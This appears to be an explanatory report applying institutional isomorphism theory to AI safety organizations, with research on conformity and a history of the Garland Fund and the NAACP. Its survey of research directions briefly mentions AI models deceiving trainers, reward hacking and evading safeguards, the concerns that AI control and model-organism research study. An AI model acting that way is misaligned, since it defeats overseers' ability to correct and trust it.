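# Pressures pushing AI safety organizations toward conventional forms and agendas

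## The organizations and the question

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents, or systems pursuing goals nobody intended. Nonprofits, teams inside AI companies and government bodies do this work. The field is small, people often move between its organizations, and some members complain that everyone has started to pursue the same few ideas. Sociologists call it institutional isomorphism when organizations in a field grow alike because funders, governments or peers reward similarity, whether or not it makes them more effective. If this has happened in AI safety, some important problems may go unstudied because working on them looks odd.

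Alignment is a narrower term than safety, and people define it in several ways. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting in Singapore that May, defines it as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. The lead writers, Casper, Mindermann and Galeev, add that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour and that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses a simpler definition, in which an aligned system acts as its developer intends.

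*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers often disagree about what they are trying to align. On the most modest conception, a model is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it, so aligning it means making it better at its job. Someone who worries about superintelligence (AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work) would find this beside the point, because a very capable system might do well on every task in testing and still have goals its makers never wanted.

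### Three kinds of organization

Independent nonprofits are the oldest kind of AI safety organization. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Redwood Research and Apollo Research followed two decades later. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an essay in the online AI publication Transformer, presents them as attempts to do fast research away from the profit motive while keeping something like academic freedom. METR, another nonprofit, measures what the newest models can do.

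OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable models, each employ safety researchers. Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety lists an alignment team, a cluster of safety systems teams and a Preparedness team at OpenAI alone. Researchers in these teams have the closest access to the newest models, but their employer has a say in what they publish.

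Governments were the last to set up AI safety organizations. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both began as "AI safety institutes", and Japan has one too. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the British, American and Japanese bodies as technical institutions with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory power. Their central activity is testing models. Policy groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and IAPS study what governments and companies should do.

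People and projects move easily between these kinds of organizations. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), then became head of safety at the American institute. METR began as a project inside ARC. Sociologists would call the whole set an organizational field, meaning a group of organizations that deal with, watch and hire from one another.

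### What they work on

Agent foundations is the oldest and most abstract technical direction. Its researchers use mathematics and philosophy to study what an idealized agent is and how to specify its goals, mostly without reference to a particular kind of AI.

Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of actual models to try to understand what the models are computing. They hope to detect a hidden goal or a lie even when a model's behaviour looks good.

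Much of the everyday work goes into training models to behave well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what those people would call helpful. The weak point is the judges because, as Delaney and colleagues explain, people find it harder to evaluate an answer as it moves beyond their understanding. Researchers call this the scalable oversight problem. One proposed remedy has an AI system grade outputs against written principles. Another, called debate, has two AI instances criticize each other's reasoning in front of a human judge.

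Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model or keep training it. People who build model organisms of misalignment deliberately give a model a flaw, such as deceptiveness, to study it and test whether a proposed safety technique catches it. The name comes from biology, where researchers use fruit flies and mice as model organisms. Multi-agent safety covers risks from AI systems interacting with each other. Safety by design means building systems that are safe from the start, for instance with a formal proof that they will behave in certain ways.

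Another direction is AI control, whose researchers assume that a model is misaligned and actively trying to get around its safeguards, and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway.

Each of these directions rests on different assumptions about what advanced AI will be like, some of which Arb Research spells out. Repeatedly correcting a model's outputs should be enough if progress is smooth, if models can't easily deceive their trainers, and if a model trained to do what people want also learns to avoid what they don't want. Control is for a world where those assumptions are false. So a field that put nearly all its people into one direction would depend heavily on one set of assumptions being right.

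### How the field grew

Almost none of this existed in 2005, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The organization now called MIRI was turning to the dangers of AI at about the same time. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and identifies a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as the point where their philosophical worries became a technical agenda. That paper set five problems for machine learning researchers, including reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. By then DeepMind and OpenAI existed, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell was setting up a center for AI safety at Berkeley, but most academics still regarded the field as fringe.

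Large language models greatly expanded the field. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, ChatGPT brought AI to a mass public in late 2022, and the UK and the US announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute the following spring. Contributors to the Singapore agenda in 2026 came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, from the British, Korean and Japanese institutes, and from nonprofits and universities on several continents. Startups such as Goodfire now sell interpretability as a product. New nonprofits also keep appearing. In June 2026, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from the British institute's alignment team and a small theory group called Timaeus had launched Sequent, since renamed Resolution.

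### Form and agenda

People who say that AI safety organizations are becoming alike may mean in form or in agenda. Form covers legal structure, staffing, written policies and how they publish, while agenda covers the problems they choose and the methods they use.

ARC and METR are similar kinds of organization with different agendas. Both are nonprofits, METR grew out of ARC, and their staff come from overlapping circles. But ARC does ambitious theoretical work on explaining what happens inside neural networks, while METR runs tests on finished models. Organizations that are set up very differently can also share an agenda. Arb Research lists Redwood, the British institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as all working on AI control, although the first is a nonprofit, the second is a government body and the other three are companies.

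The distinction matters because an organization's form is much easier to see than its agenda. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, for example, counts twelve AI developers that have published a frontier safety policy and dates the first policy to September 2023. These policies link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The companies converged rapidly on this type of document, but the documents alone don't show whether their researchers had also begun to study the same things.

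### When is a problem neglected?

The worry about convergence is mostly about what work gets left out, and the facts about that are disputed. In June 2026, Nguyen and Barnett claimed in *PSA: Almost nobody is working on alignment* that most of the AI safety community does not work on making superintelligent AI follow human values or instructions. They listed only a few exceptions, including ARC, probably the newly announced Sequent, and parts of Google DeepMind.

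Commenters on the post objected to the counting. One put the number of people doing direct alignment work at a few hundred, including those working on interpretability, better methods of supervision, and how models generalize. The commenter argued that excluding this work because it is incremental stretches the definition. Nguyen and Barnett were counting only work aimed squarely at superintelligence, so the two sides were largely measuring different things. But the same commenter thought machine learning researchers and policymakers "predictably" underrate foundational work.

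Commenters also disagreed about why an area is empty. One argued that theoretical alignment is in a slump because it no longer fits how AI is built. Five years ago, this commenter said, people expected that building general AI would take deep insight into intelligence, and that the same insight would show how to steer it. Then engineers built very capable systems through scale and trial and error, and the theory had nothing to apply to. If that is right, researchers left for good reasons, and the area is empty because the field learned. Others disagreed. One replied that theory such as ARC's applies directly to language models, but with higher risk and higher possible reward. Incremental work naturally looks better each year as current models come closer to the ones people worry about. Another commenter argued that the difficulty of theoretical work is no reason to do empirical work if empirical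 work will not prevent disaster.

Counts of people or papers can't show whether a problem is worryingly neglected. That depends on whether it deserves more effort than it gets, which researchers disagree about. Delaney and colleagues found few or no papers from the three leading companies on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design as of mid-2024, and little commercial incentive to pursue them. They explicitly left open how promising each approach was. Some of the apparent gaps may also not be real, because companies do not publish everything, and Arb Research admits that its review mostly captures work on problems that already lend themselves to a paper.

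### Three questions, and who has tested them

Resolution's founders think safety work has converged, at least inside the companies. In *Sequent scale and automation*, Irving and colleagues (2026) write that the companies' safety work has largely narrowed to "too few total bets", most of them purely empirical, and give "the pull to uniformity" as a reason for staying independent. They were recruiting and raising money at the time, so they had an interest in making the alternatives look uniform, but Irving has worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind and knows such teams from the inside. Casper and Mindermann describe something similar more positively, as "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities" across companies, countries and institutions. However, their agenda went through several rounds of comment expressly to find common ground, and a process like that will produce agreement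 on paper whether or not the participants' own research looks alike.

Why the organizations might have converged is a separate question. Institutional theory attributes convergence to pressure from those an organization depends on, to imitation, and to shared training and networks. The rival explanation is that the same evidence persuaded everyone. These explanations are hard to tell apart in the case of interpretability research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one branch of it misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. An enthusiast would reply that the early results were good, and the surge is consistent with either explanation. *Competition or Imitation?* (Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, 2021) describes this as a general failing of research on organizations, in which scholars for decades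 treated similar behavior at the same time as evidence that organizations were copying each other.

Irving and colleagues see both benefits and risks in convergence. They want one organization to pursue many approaches because ideas from one area fill gaps in another, and groups that compare notes every six months will have few chances to do so if superintelligence is a few years away. They also fear that a single organization will drift towards a single approach, so they plan to give each research director substantial autonomy over direction and hiring.

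No published study appears to have tested any of this directly on AI safety organizations. The nearest application of the theory is Untangled's *The Responsible AI Cage*, an essay based on anecdote about the neighbouring field of responsible AI. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (2024) applies the theory to real cases, but these are financial firms managing the risks of AI. Regulation partly explained the similarities between those firms, though the details still varied from one firm to the next.

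Other work is more directly about AI safety but does not test the theory. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that an AI company that alone accepted hostile replication of its safety claims would be at a disadvantage against its competitors, and suggests that regulators and standards bodies could build such requirements into existing rules. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of expert views on research with human participants, concludes that leading institutions in AI safety and ethics strongly influence which agendas count as legitimate. It also notes that a computational paper can cost less than a thousand dollars, while a rigorous study of people using AI can cost hundreds of thousands, so researchers might use the same methods simply because those are the ones they can afford. A direct test would have to follow a set of AI safety organizations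 over several years and check whether their agendas changed when the evidence did, or when their funders, employers and regulators did.

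## How institutional theory explains organizations growing alike

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic explanation of why modern organizations look alike. He argued that bureaucracy, with its written rules and ranks of officials, spread mainly because it was efficient. Firms and states that organized this way tended to beat their rivals. Weber compared the result to an iron cage because people could hardly get out once they had built it.

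In 1983, the American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that bureaucracy had already become the dominant form of organization, yet organizations were still growing more alike, now under pressure from the state and the professions more than from the market. Their article has since been reprinted as *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000). Its central claim is that once a group of organizations has become a field, sensible people who try to change their own organizations paradoxically make them more similar, because each is responding to others who are doing the same.

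A field in this sense forms gradually. Its members must interact more, recognize who the leaders are, follow a growing amount of news about one another, and come to see themselves as part of a common enterprise. AI safety now meets these conditions.

DiMaggio and Powell distinguished two kinds of isomorphism. In competitive isomorphism, which is close to what Weber described, organizations in the same market become alike because those that differ adapt or fail. DiMaggio and Powell accepted that this happens, especially where competition is open. Institutional isomorphism happens because organizations also compete for political power and for legitimacy, meaning acceptance as a proper organization of their kind. An AI safety nonprofit has no ordinary customers who can tell whether its product works, so legitimacy can matter more.

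### Three mechanisms

Coercive pressure on an organization comes from other organizations it depends on and from society's expectations. In the 1930s, American social service agencies relied on United Charities for support, and its demands made their structures, methods and even philosophies more uniform. DiMaggio and Powell also described alternative "free schools" that saw little value in hierarchy but had to name a principal because the district superintendent needed somebody to negotiate with.

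Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When people don't know what works, or can't agree on what they want, they copy an organization that seems to be doing well. One of DiMaggio and Powell's examples is a public television station in a large city that reorganized itself into divisions, as big companies do. Some services were duplicated as a result, and the station's executives doubted that the new structure was more efficient, but they were sure it would impress the businesses they dealt with. The example is slightly awkward, since the executives seem to have been pleasing their partners as much as copying them. DiMaggio and Powell admitted that the mechanisms mix in practice.

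Normative pressure comes through the professions, and it can make organizations alike without anyone forcing or copying anyone else. People who took the same degrees and belong to the same networks bring to work the same ideas about what the problems are and how to solve them competently. Hiring strengthens this effect, because employers who recruit from a few universities and from each other end up with nearly interchangeable managers.

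The same decision could come from any of the three pressures. A nonprofit might start an interpretability project because its main funder asked for proposals on interpretability, because its director has no idea what will work and has noticed that Anthropic does it, or because the last four people it hired all trained in interpretability and wanted to continue. An outsider couldn't tell these cases apart without knowing who made the decision, when, and what information they had.

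### When convergence should be strongest

DiMaggio and Powell derived a dozen hypotheses from the mechanisms about which organizations and fields would converge most. Eight of the hypotheses apply fairly directly to AI safety, although they were written long before the field existed.

Institutional theory predicts that the more an organization depends on another, the more it will come to resemble it in structure, climate and what its people pay attention to. A safety team inside an AI company depends on the company for salaries, computing power and access to models, so over time it should drift towards work that helps the company's products. A nonprofit should pick up the priorities and working habits of its main funder. The prediction would be weakened if safety teams kept their agendas as their companies became more commercial, or if nonprofits continued the same research after switching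 to a very different funder.

Concentrated funding should strengthen this effect, because an organization with only one possible source of money can't refuse that source's demands. Across a field, organizations should be more alike when their funders are fewer and more similar. AI safety should therefore have become more uniform when its funding was more concentrated, and less uniform when different kinds of funders arrived. A dominant funder whose grantees work on many unrelated agendas would be a counterexample, which is possible because a grantmaker can deliberately fund varied work.

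According to institutional theory, uncertainty about methods should lead organizations to copy each other, and AI safety is an extreme case of such uncertainty. Nobody can check whether an alignment technique works on a superintelligence until one exists, but a tester can check fairly quickly whether a current model will carry out a particular cyberattack. Copying should therefore be most common among groups working on distant problems and least common among those testing current models. If the groups with the most speculative problems had the most varied methods, that would count against the theory.

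Ambiguous goals should also make an organization more likely to copy the leaders in its field. An organization that can't show it is meeting its goals has to rely on looking respectable, and copying a leader is an easy way to avoid an internal fight about what the goals are. Researchers who disagree about what alignment means are at risk of this. If this is right, a nonprofit with a mission as broad as making AI safe should follow the leaders more closely than METR, which has the narrower job of measuring what models can do. It would count against this prediction if groups with broad missions stayed the same for years while narrower ones changed whenever a leading company did.

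Hiring by academic credentials should make organizations alike because graduates have already learned which problems researchers in their discipline respect. A safety group full of people with machine learning doctorates should prefer problems that make good machine learning papers. One could compare its agenda with those of groups that hire philosophers, mathematicians or self-taught programmers, and if the agendas looked the same, credentials would have little effect on them. A difference would not by itself show that credentials shaped the agendas, because a group that has already decided to run experiments on neural networks has good reason to hire people who know how.

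DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations to grow more alike when their managers take part in trade and professional associations. In AI safety, the nearest equivalents are probably conferences, training programmes and meetings such as the one that produced the Singapore agenda. Organizations whose leaders attend these should therefore grow more alike than those whose leaders do not. But if the regular attenders were already running similar organizations before they met, the meetings did not cause that similarity.

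Dealing with the state should also make organizations in a field more alike, since government agencies apply general rules and ask everyone for the same reports. Companies that answer to the same regulator, and nonprofits that bid for the same public contracts, should end up with similar procedures. This explanation would look doubtful if organizations with no government dealings became alike just as fast.

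The last of the eight predictions is that a field should converge faster when there are fewer models to copy. Frontier safety policies did spread quickly, but the companies also faced the same political attention at the same time, and might have moved as fast with ten templates to choose from. Better evidence, though against the prediction, would be founders who had seen only one or two examples and still kept inventing new forms.

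AI safety meets several of these conditions at once, so its organizations are likely to converge if the theory is right. For the same reason, convergence alone would not show which condition caused it.

### Early and late adopters

One finding that DiMaggio and Powell relied on suggests a way to test whether organizations adopt a practice because they need it, which is to check whether their circumstances predict adoption. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied how American cities adopted civil service rules, which fill government jobs through examinations and formal procedures instead of political favours. The early adopters had local reasons, and characteristics such as the size of a city and of its immigrant population helped predict which cities would adopt the rules. Those characteristics no longer predicted adoption among later cities. DiMaggio and Powell concluded that civil service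 rules had by then become part of what a proper city government looked like, so cities adopted them whether or not they had the original problem.

If organizations adopt something because they need it, their needs should predict who adopts it. A company that trains the most capable models has an obvious use for a policy on dangerous capabilities. A company whose models are years behind has much less use for one, and if it publishes a similar policy anyway, a wish to look respectable becomes a more plausible motive. Someone could apply the same test to research by asking whether the first organizations to set up interpretability teams had some special reason to, and whether the later ones did.

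The pattern could also result from shared learning. If the early cities had shown that examinations produce better officials, every city would have had a good reason to adopt them, whatever its population, and local characteristics would have stopped predicting adoption. Separating the two explanations would also require knowing what the late adopters had seen of the early results and whether the rules helped them.

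### Ceremony and practice

DiMaggio and Powell built on an earlier theory from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Meyer and Rowan observed that many organizations do not run the way their own charts and rules describe, which is puzzling if formal structure is supposed to coordinate the work. They argued that much of this structure exists to satisfy outsiders. They called the beliefs behind it myths, meaning that people take for granted that a rational organization has a personnel department or a research unit, without checking whether these units achieve anything.

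An organization that lacks the features people expect of it looks negligent and risks losing support. Meyer and Rowan's examples include the safety department and the No Smoking sign, which protects an organization from charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. They also mentioned econometric forecasts that help a plan look sound to investors although "no one may read, understand, or believe them".

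General rules often fit a particular person's work badly. An organization that enforced them strictly would work less well, and one that inspected itself closely would document its own inconsistencies. So organizations keep the structure but let staff work in their own way, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They also avoid measuring results. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat and pay less attention to how many they cure. Boards and accrediting agencies generally accept credentials and vague goals at face value.

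Meyer and Rowan thought decoupling most likely where outsiders find the output hard to judge. It is much easier to inspect a car than what a school has taught someone. They grouped research units with schools, and research meant to prevent a disaster that has not happened yet must be among the hardest work to judge. They did not consider decoupling fraudulent, since staff who believe in the organization often work hard behind the scenes to make things function. They also took no position on whether decoupled organizations are less effective overall.

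Meyer and Rowan expected organizations in one industry to look alike on paper while showing "much diversity in actual practice". If they are right, convergence in form is weak evidence of convergence in agenda. This is fairly good news for someone worried about neglected problems, because a nonprofit with a conventional board and strategy document could still have a researcher working on something very odd. But an AI company's safety policy could also satisfy the public while nobody in the company changes what they do, which is bad news for someone worried about AI companies.

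DiMaggio and Powell predicted that dependence would change organizations' behaviour as well as their structure. The agencies that depended on United Charities, for example, altered their methods. They also pointed out that ceremonial changes can have real effects later. People appointed for the sake of appearances still want their jobs to matter, so they argue for their function and may gradually gain power. A company that appoints a head of safety to quiet its critics has also given someone a reason to ask for more staff and computing power.

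Researchers can settle this for a given company by looking at what it has given up for safety, such as how much computing power the safety team gets or whether a bad test result has ever delayed a release. Research nonprofits are harder to assess because their agenda is itself part of what they present to funders. Meyer and Rowan observed that attaching the right label to an activity can make outsiders value it. A researcher might describe an old project in newly popular terms without changing the work. A study that sorted organizations by the words in their grant proposals would then count this relabelling as convergence.

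### Rival explanations

Institutional pressure is one of several things that could make AI safety organizations alike. Another is selection. The organizational ecologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organizations have great difficulty changing, and that populations of organizations change mostly because some members close and new ones replace them. On this view, a field could become uniform without any organization changing its agenda, if unusual organizations closed and conventional ones multiplied.

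One can check whether selection or institutional pressure made organizations alike by following individual organizations through time. The survivors should have changed under institutional pressure but be doing roughly what they always did under selection. Even then, selection could have happened for different reasons. Organizations may close because their work was poor, but Meyer and Rowan predicted that unconventional ones would also fail for lack of legitimacy, whatever the quality of their work. The closing of an unusual institution such as the Future of Humanity Institute therefore doesn't support either explanation until one knows why it happened.

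A second rival explanation is elite choice. A few powerful people may prefer certain kinds of work and have the money or authority to get them. This overlaps with coercive pressure, but it assumes that someone intended the result, whereas DiMaggio and Powell's paradox does not. They allowed elites a role, mainly while a field is taking shape, when a few people can set a pattern that others later follow without question. Meyer and Rowan similarly argued that powerful organizations try to get their own procedures built into law and public opinion so that rivals have to compete on those terms. If elites chose the result, there should be records of the choice, and the field should change soon after the elites change their minds. If the pattern outlasts the people who wanted it, elite choice needs to be supplemented by some further explanation.

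Organizations also grow alike through shared learning, which most researchers would probably give as the reason for their own choices. In *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010), the sociologist Jens Beckert distinguishes attraction from mimesis. In attraction, people adopt a model because they expect it to get better results. In mimesis, they adopt it because they can't work out what would be best, and copying at least protects them from blame if things go wrong. One of Beckert's examples of mimesis is "zero tolerance" policing, which American cities copied from New York in the 1990s although nobody could establish that it had reduced crime there.

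People who adopted a research method because of its results should behave differently from people who copied a prestigious group. Those persuaded by the results should be able to name them, should have adopted the method soon after they came out, and should lose interest if later results are bad. Copiers are more likely to adopt a method when the prestigious group does and to keep it until that group drops it. Shared learning would also be a more convincing explanation if groups that rarely talk to each other and have different funders reached the same conclusion separately.

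Pressure can shape an outcome even when the people who bring it about are sincere, as Beckert's account of German competition law shows. Before 1945, cartels organized much of German industry. The American occupation authorities wanted an antitrust law, and they found a small, marginal group of German economists, the Freiburg School, who already opposed cartels. The Americans sponsored training and visits to the United States, and members of the group moved into important positions in drafting the law, which passed in 1957. American power had a great deal to do with these economists' beliefs ending up in the statute. A professional community then grew up around the law and later influenced European law.

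Something similar could happen in AI safety even if everyone is sincere. If a grantmaker funds people who already believe in a particular approach, those people will train students and hire colleagues. After some years, a researcher interviewing people in the field would find it full of people who had honestly weighed the evidence and agreed with the grantmaker. Interviews alone would make this look like shared learning. To tell the difference, the researcher would also have to find the people who weighed the same evidence, disagreed, and didn't get funded.

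### Why organizations also grow apart

The Freiburg story is one of convergence, but Beckert mainly argued that sociologists had become too interested in convergence. The same forces can also make organizations less alike, and Beckert examined each of them, adding competition to the three identified in 1983.

A powerful body may not want others to share its institutions. Colonial governments could have copied their home institutions abroad, but chose to give their colonial subjects different political rights. Power can also fail against arrangements that already have strong local defenders. Attraction can lead to different choices too, because people with different training are attracted to different things. France, Britain and the United States faced similar problems with railways in the nineteenth century but adopted different policies, because their officials had different ideas of how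 a government solves a problem. Similarly, an agent foundations researcher and a machine learning engineer could watch the same model misbehave and come away with different research plans.

Institutions also have to suit their circumstances. A leading company with its own large models and plenty of computing power has good reason to study the inside of those models. A small nonprofit with neither would do better to work on theory than to copy the company, even if the company's choice were right for the company. People also sometimes reject an approach because of where it comes from. German lawmakers in the early twentieth century rejected a British-style estate tax as culturally alien, without much attention to its effect on the budget. A group founded out of distrust of AI companies might likewise reject a research programme because it came from one.

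Competition makes firms more alike when they all sell a standard product and buyers care mainly about price. Where products can differ, firms watch each other and look for a niche. AI safety nonprofits compete for grants, and some funders like to support neglected problems, so being different can help a nonprofit raise money. Resolution's founders presented being different as a selling point when they complained about uniformity elsewhere.

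Beckert listed the conditions that favour convergence and those that favour divergence, but conceded that they were "still relatively vague". Most of the cases also concern national laws and institutions, which are very different from a nonprofit with twenty employees. But the practical advice seems right. Researchers who look for isomorphism will tend to find it, so a study of AI safety organizations should allow for the possibility that they have grown apart.

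### Seeing pressure everywhere

Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein (1999), in *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge*, found that scholars using DiMaggio and Powell's article favoured the mimetic mechanism, even where coercive or normative pressure could have explained the same data. For instance, when firms adopt a practice one after another, the same customer may have asked them all for it.

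The mistake would matter in AI safety because different causes need different remedies. People who call a popular agenda a fad are usually claiming that researchers copied each other. If they did, better evidence about what works might be enough to change the researchers' minds. But if the cause is a funder's preferences, researchers could all privately agree that the agenda is overrated and still be unable to leave it.

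Charley Johnson's essay in Untangled applies the theory to "responsible AI" without measuring anything. Organizations in this field publish principles, convene advisory boards and hire people to lead on ethics. Johnson claims that much of this signals membership of the field, and that whether it changes any decisions is largely secondary. Johnson also argues that people in the field now ask how to adopt AI responsibly and have stopped asking whether to adopt it, because anyone who raises that question seems naive.

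This is plausible, and it is close to what Meyer and Rowan would have predicted. But Johnson does not count principles documents, compare the field with how it looked ten years earlier, or check whether organizations with advisory boards make different decisions from those without. The essay also overstates the original theory. Johnson writes that the similarity DiMaggio and Powell observed had "nothing to do with efficiency", but they claimed only that organizations can become more similar without necessarily becoming more efficient.

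The essay's main example is a public argument about whether philanthropists should fund AI in government. Erie Meyer had objected that grants requiring the use of AI commit people to it before anyone has looked at the problem. Johnson calls this coercive isomorphism, and the label fits if the grants do work that way. Jennifer Pahlka, a government reformer, replied that philanthropy should fund such work, partly because people who use AI in their own lives now expect more from public services. Johnson treats this reply as normative isomorphism, but Pahlka gave reasons, and someone persuaded by them would not be conforming. Johnson then takes their public disagreement as a sign that the cage "has gaps in it". If agreement shows that the cage exists and disagreement shows only that it has gaps, it is hard to see what Pahlka or Meyer could have written that would have counted against the theory.

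## What studies of other organizations found

Researchers have tested institutional theory on colleges, hospitals, newspapers and many other kinds of organization, usually with far more data than anyone has on AI safety organizations. Pressure to conform seems to make organizations more alike, but the average effect is small, and in one large study the organizations became less alike.

### How strong the pressures are

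Researchers have studied convergence in form most directly among nonprofits. Maier, Meyer and Steinbereithner (2016) call the trend in their title, *Nonprofit Organizations Becoming Business-Like*, a well-established global phenomenon, but complain that researchers study it under many overlapping names. *How the Iron Cage Evolves*, a 2016 conference paper on American nonprofits, cites Hwang and Powell (2009) on the demand for management practices borrowed from business, and adds that ideas of what counts as rational management change over time. A list of "conventional" features therefore needs a date, because a nonprofit with those features could look old-fashioned a decade later.

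*Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (Heugens and Lander, 2007) pooled 234 correlations from 51 studies to find out how much these pressures matter in general. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1, where zero means no relationship. Most of the 234 linked a measure of pressure to how similar organizations were, and the rest linked similarity to how well organizations did. The measures of coercive pressure were legal requirements and dependence on someone else's resources, and the measures of normative pressure were formal credentials and professional networks.

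| Relationship | Results pooled | Average correlation | Range covering 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive pressure and similarity | 56 | 0.07 | −0.16 to 0.30 |
| Mimetic pressure and similarity | 89 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Normative pressure and similarity | 39 | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.28 |
| Similarity and reputation | 16 | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.28 |
| Similarity and substantive performance | 34 | 0.24 | −0.15 to 0.63 |

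Each kind of pressure accounted for about one percent of the variation in similarity, a share calculated by squaring the correlation. Mimetic pressure had a small but consistent effect, while the effects of coercive and normative pressure varied so much that in some settings the organizations under more pressure were probably less alike.

Dependence on another organization's resources had a correlation of about 0.2 with similarity in policies and almost none with similarity in structure. This is roughly the reverse of what Meyer and Rowan's work suggests, since they thought organizations satisfied outsiders mainly through their formal structure. If the result held for AI safety, a funder would affect what a nonprofit does more than how it is organized. But the figure for structure comes from only eight results, and an organization can adopt a policy without following it.

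Heugens and Lander also separated different reasons for copying. Organizations tended slightly to copy practices that were common or that large and successful organizations used. The correlation for copying practices that seemed to have produced good results was close to zero. This is some evidence against the view that organizations converge mostly by learning what works, but it rests on ten results, and the other correlations were small too. The largest correlation for any pressure, about 0.3, was for formal credentials, but it was based on only seven results.

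There are good reasons not to rely heavily on any of these numbers. Studies that compared organizations at a single moment found larger effects than studies that followed them over time. Heugens and Lander suggested this may be because convergence comes in episodes, but the single-moment studies may also have picked up other differences between the organizations. More recent studies reported larger effects than older ones, and Heugens and Lander suspected that results against the theory had become harder to publish. They had to leave out most of the articles they found because these didn't report usable correlations. In a later article, *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)* (2009), they concluded that social structure influences organizations only weakly.

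### Whether conformity pays

Heugens and Lander concluded in 2007 that conformity brought organizations symbolic benefits, such as public endorsement and a better reputation, but not substantive ones. In 2009 they concluded that it improved both symbolic and substantive performance. The 2007 figures already pointed toward the later conclusion, because the average effect was larger for substantive performance than for symbolic performance, though it also varied greatly. Conformity seems to help an organization's reputation fairly reliably, while its effect on substantive performance depends on the setting and may sometimes be negative.

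"Substantive performance" is also a generous label for Heugens and Lander's examples, lower compliance costs and higher stock market valuations, which partly reflect the approval of regulators and investors. A correlation can't show whether conforming made organizations successful or success made it easier for them to adopt the expected features.

*Exploring the limits of the new institutionalism* (Kraatz and Zajac, 1996) followed 631 private liberal arts colleges in the United States from 1971 to 1986 to see what happens to organizations that break with convention. By convention, these colleges taught the arts and sciences and left job training to others. Institutional theorists would have expected them to keep doing so, to imitate the most prestigious colleges, and to suffer if they did neither.

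Many of the colleges added professional and vocational courses anyway. Local economic and demographic conditions and changes in what students wanted strongly predicted which ones did. The colleges became less alike over the period and generally did not imitate the most prestigious ones. Breaking with convention did not hurt enrollment or survival, and often helped.

This is strong evidence that conformity isn't inevitable, because Kraatz and Zajac followed the same colleges for fifteen years, and colleges have well-established norms. It also fits Beckert's argument that competition can make organizations less alike. But colleges have students, who pay fees and can go elsewhere, so a college that offered what students wanted could survive the disapproval of other academics. A safety nonprofit funded only by grants couldn't survive this way if its funders shared its peers' disapproval. Enrollment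 and survival are also weak evidence of whether the colleges taught anyone better.

### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis used letters and board minutes from one funder and one organization to try to show how the funder changed the organization's agenda, which correlations can't show. Francis calls it "movement capture" when private funders use their money to influence the decisions of organizations that need it.

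The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) spent its early years fighting lynching and mob violence. Its leaders thought Black Americans had to be safe from murder before they could benefit from other rights. The campaign they began in 1916 had some success. The House of Representatives passed an anti-lynching bill, although it died in the Senate. In 1923 the NAACP won a Supreme Court case, Moore v. Dempsey, for Black defendants whom a mob-dominated court in Arkansas had sentenced to death.

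The Garland Fund began in 1922 with about a million dollars that Charles Garland, a young radical, had inherited and did not want. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to let a board of left-wing directors give it away. Garland told the directors not to use the money to control any group's policy. At first the Fund simply responded to applications, and it gave the NAACP about $3,400 to publicize the anti-lynching bill.

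But the directors' main interests were labor and education. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, a leader of the NAACP and the only Black member of the Fund's board, wrote a report on what the Fund should do for Black Americans. He made five proposals, putting the campaign against lynching first and fairer school funding last. Later that year Baldwin drew up a ranking for the board that put the labor movement first, research and education second, and the protection of minorities third.

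In May 1929 the board stopped taking applications and decided to fund only projects that its own members or committees sponsored. Francis regards this as the turning point. That October a committee of three directors, including Johnson and the Fund's treasurer, Morris Ernst, proposed giving the NAACP about $300,000 for a legal campaign. The smallest item in their budget was $10,000 for fighting lynching.

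Other directors had doubts, and the committee cut the plan to $100,000. The treasurer pressed Walter White of the NAACP for a new draft. White stalled, then asked the treasurer to explain what was wanted and promised, "I will give you what you want". He sent the draft with a note disclaiming any "pride of authorship". The final plan covered lawsuits over schools, segregated railway cars, juries and housing, and no longer aimed to fight racial violence. The board approved it in 1930 by six to five.

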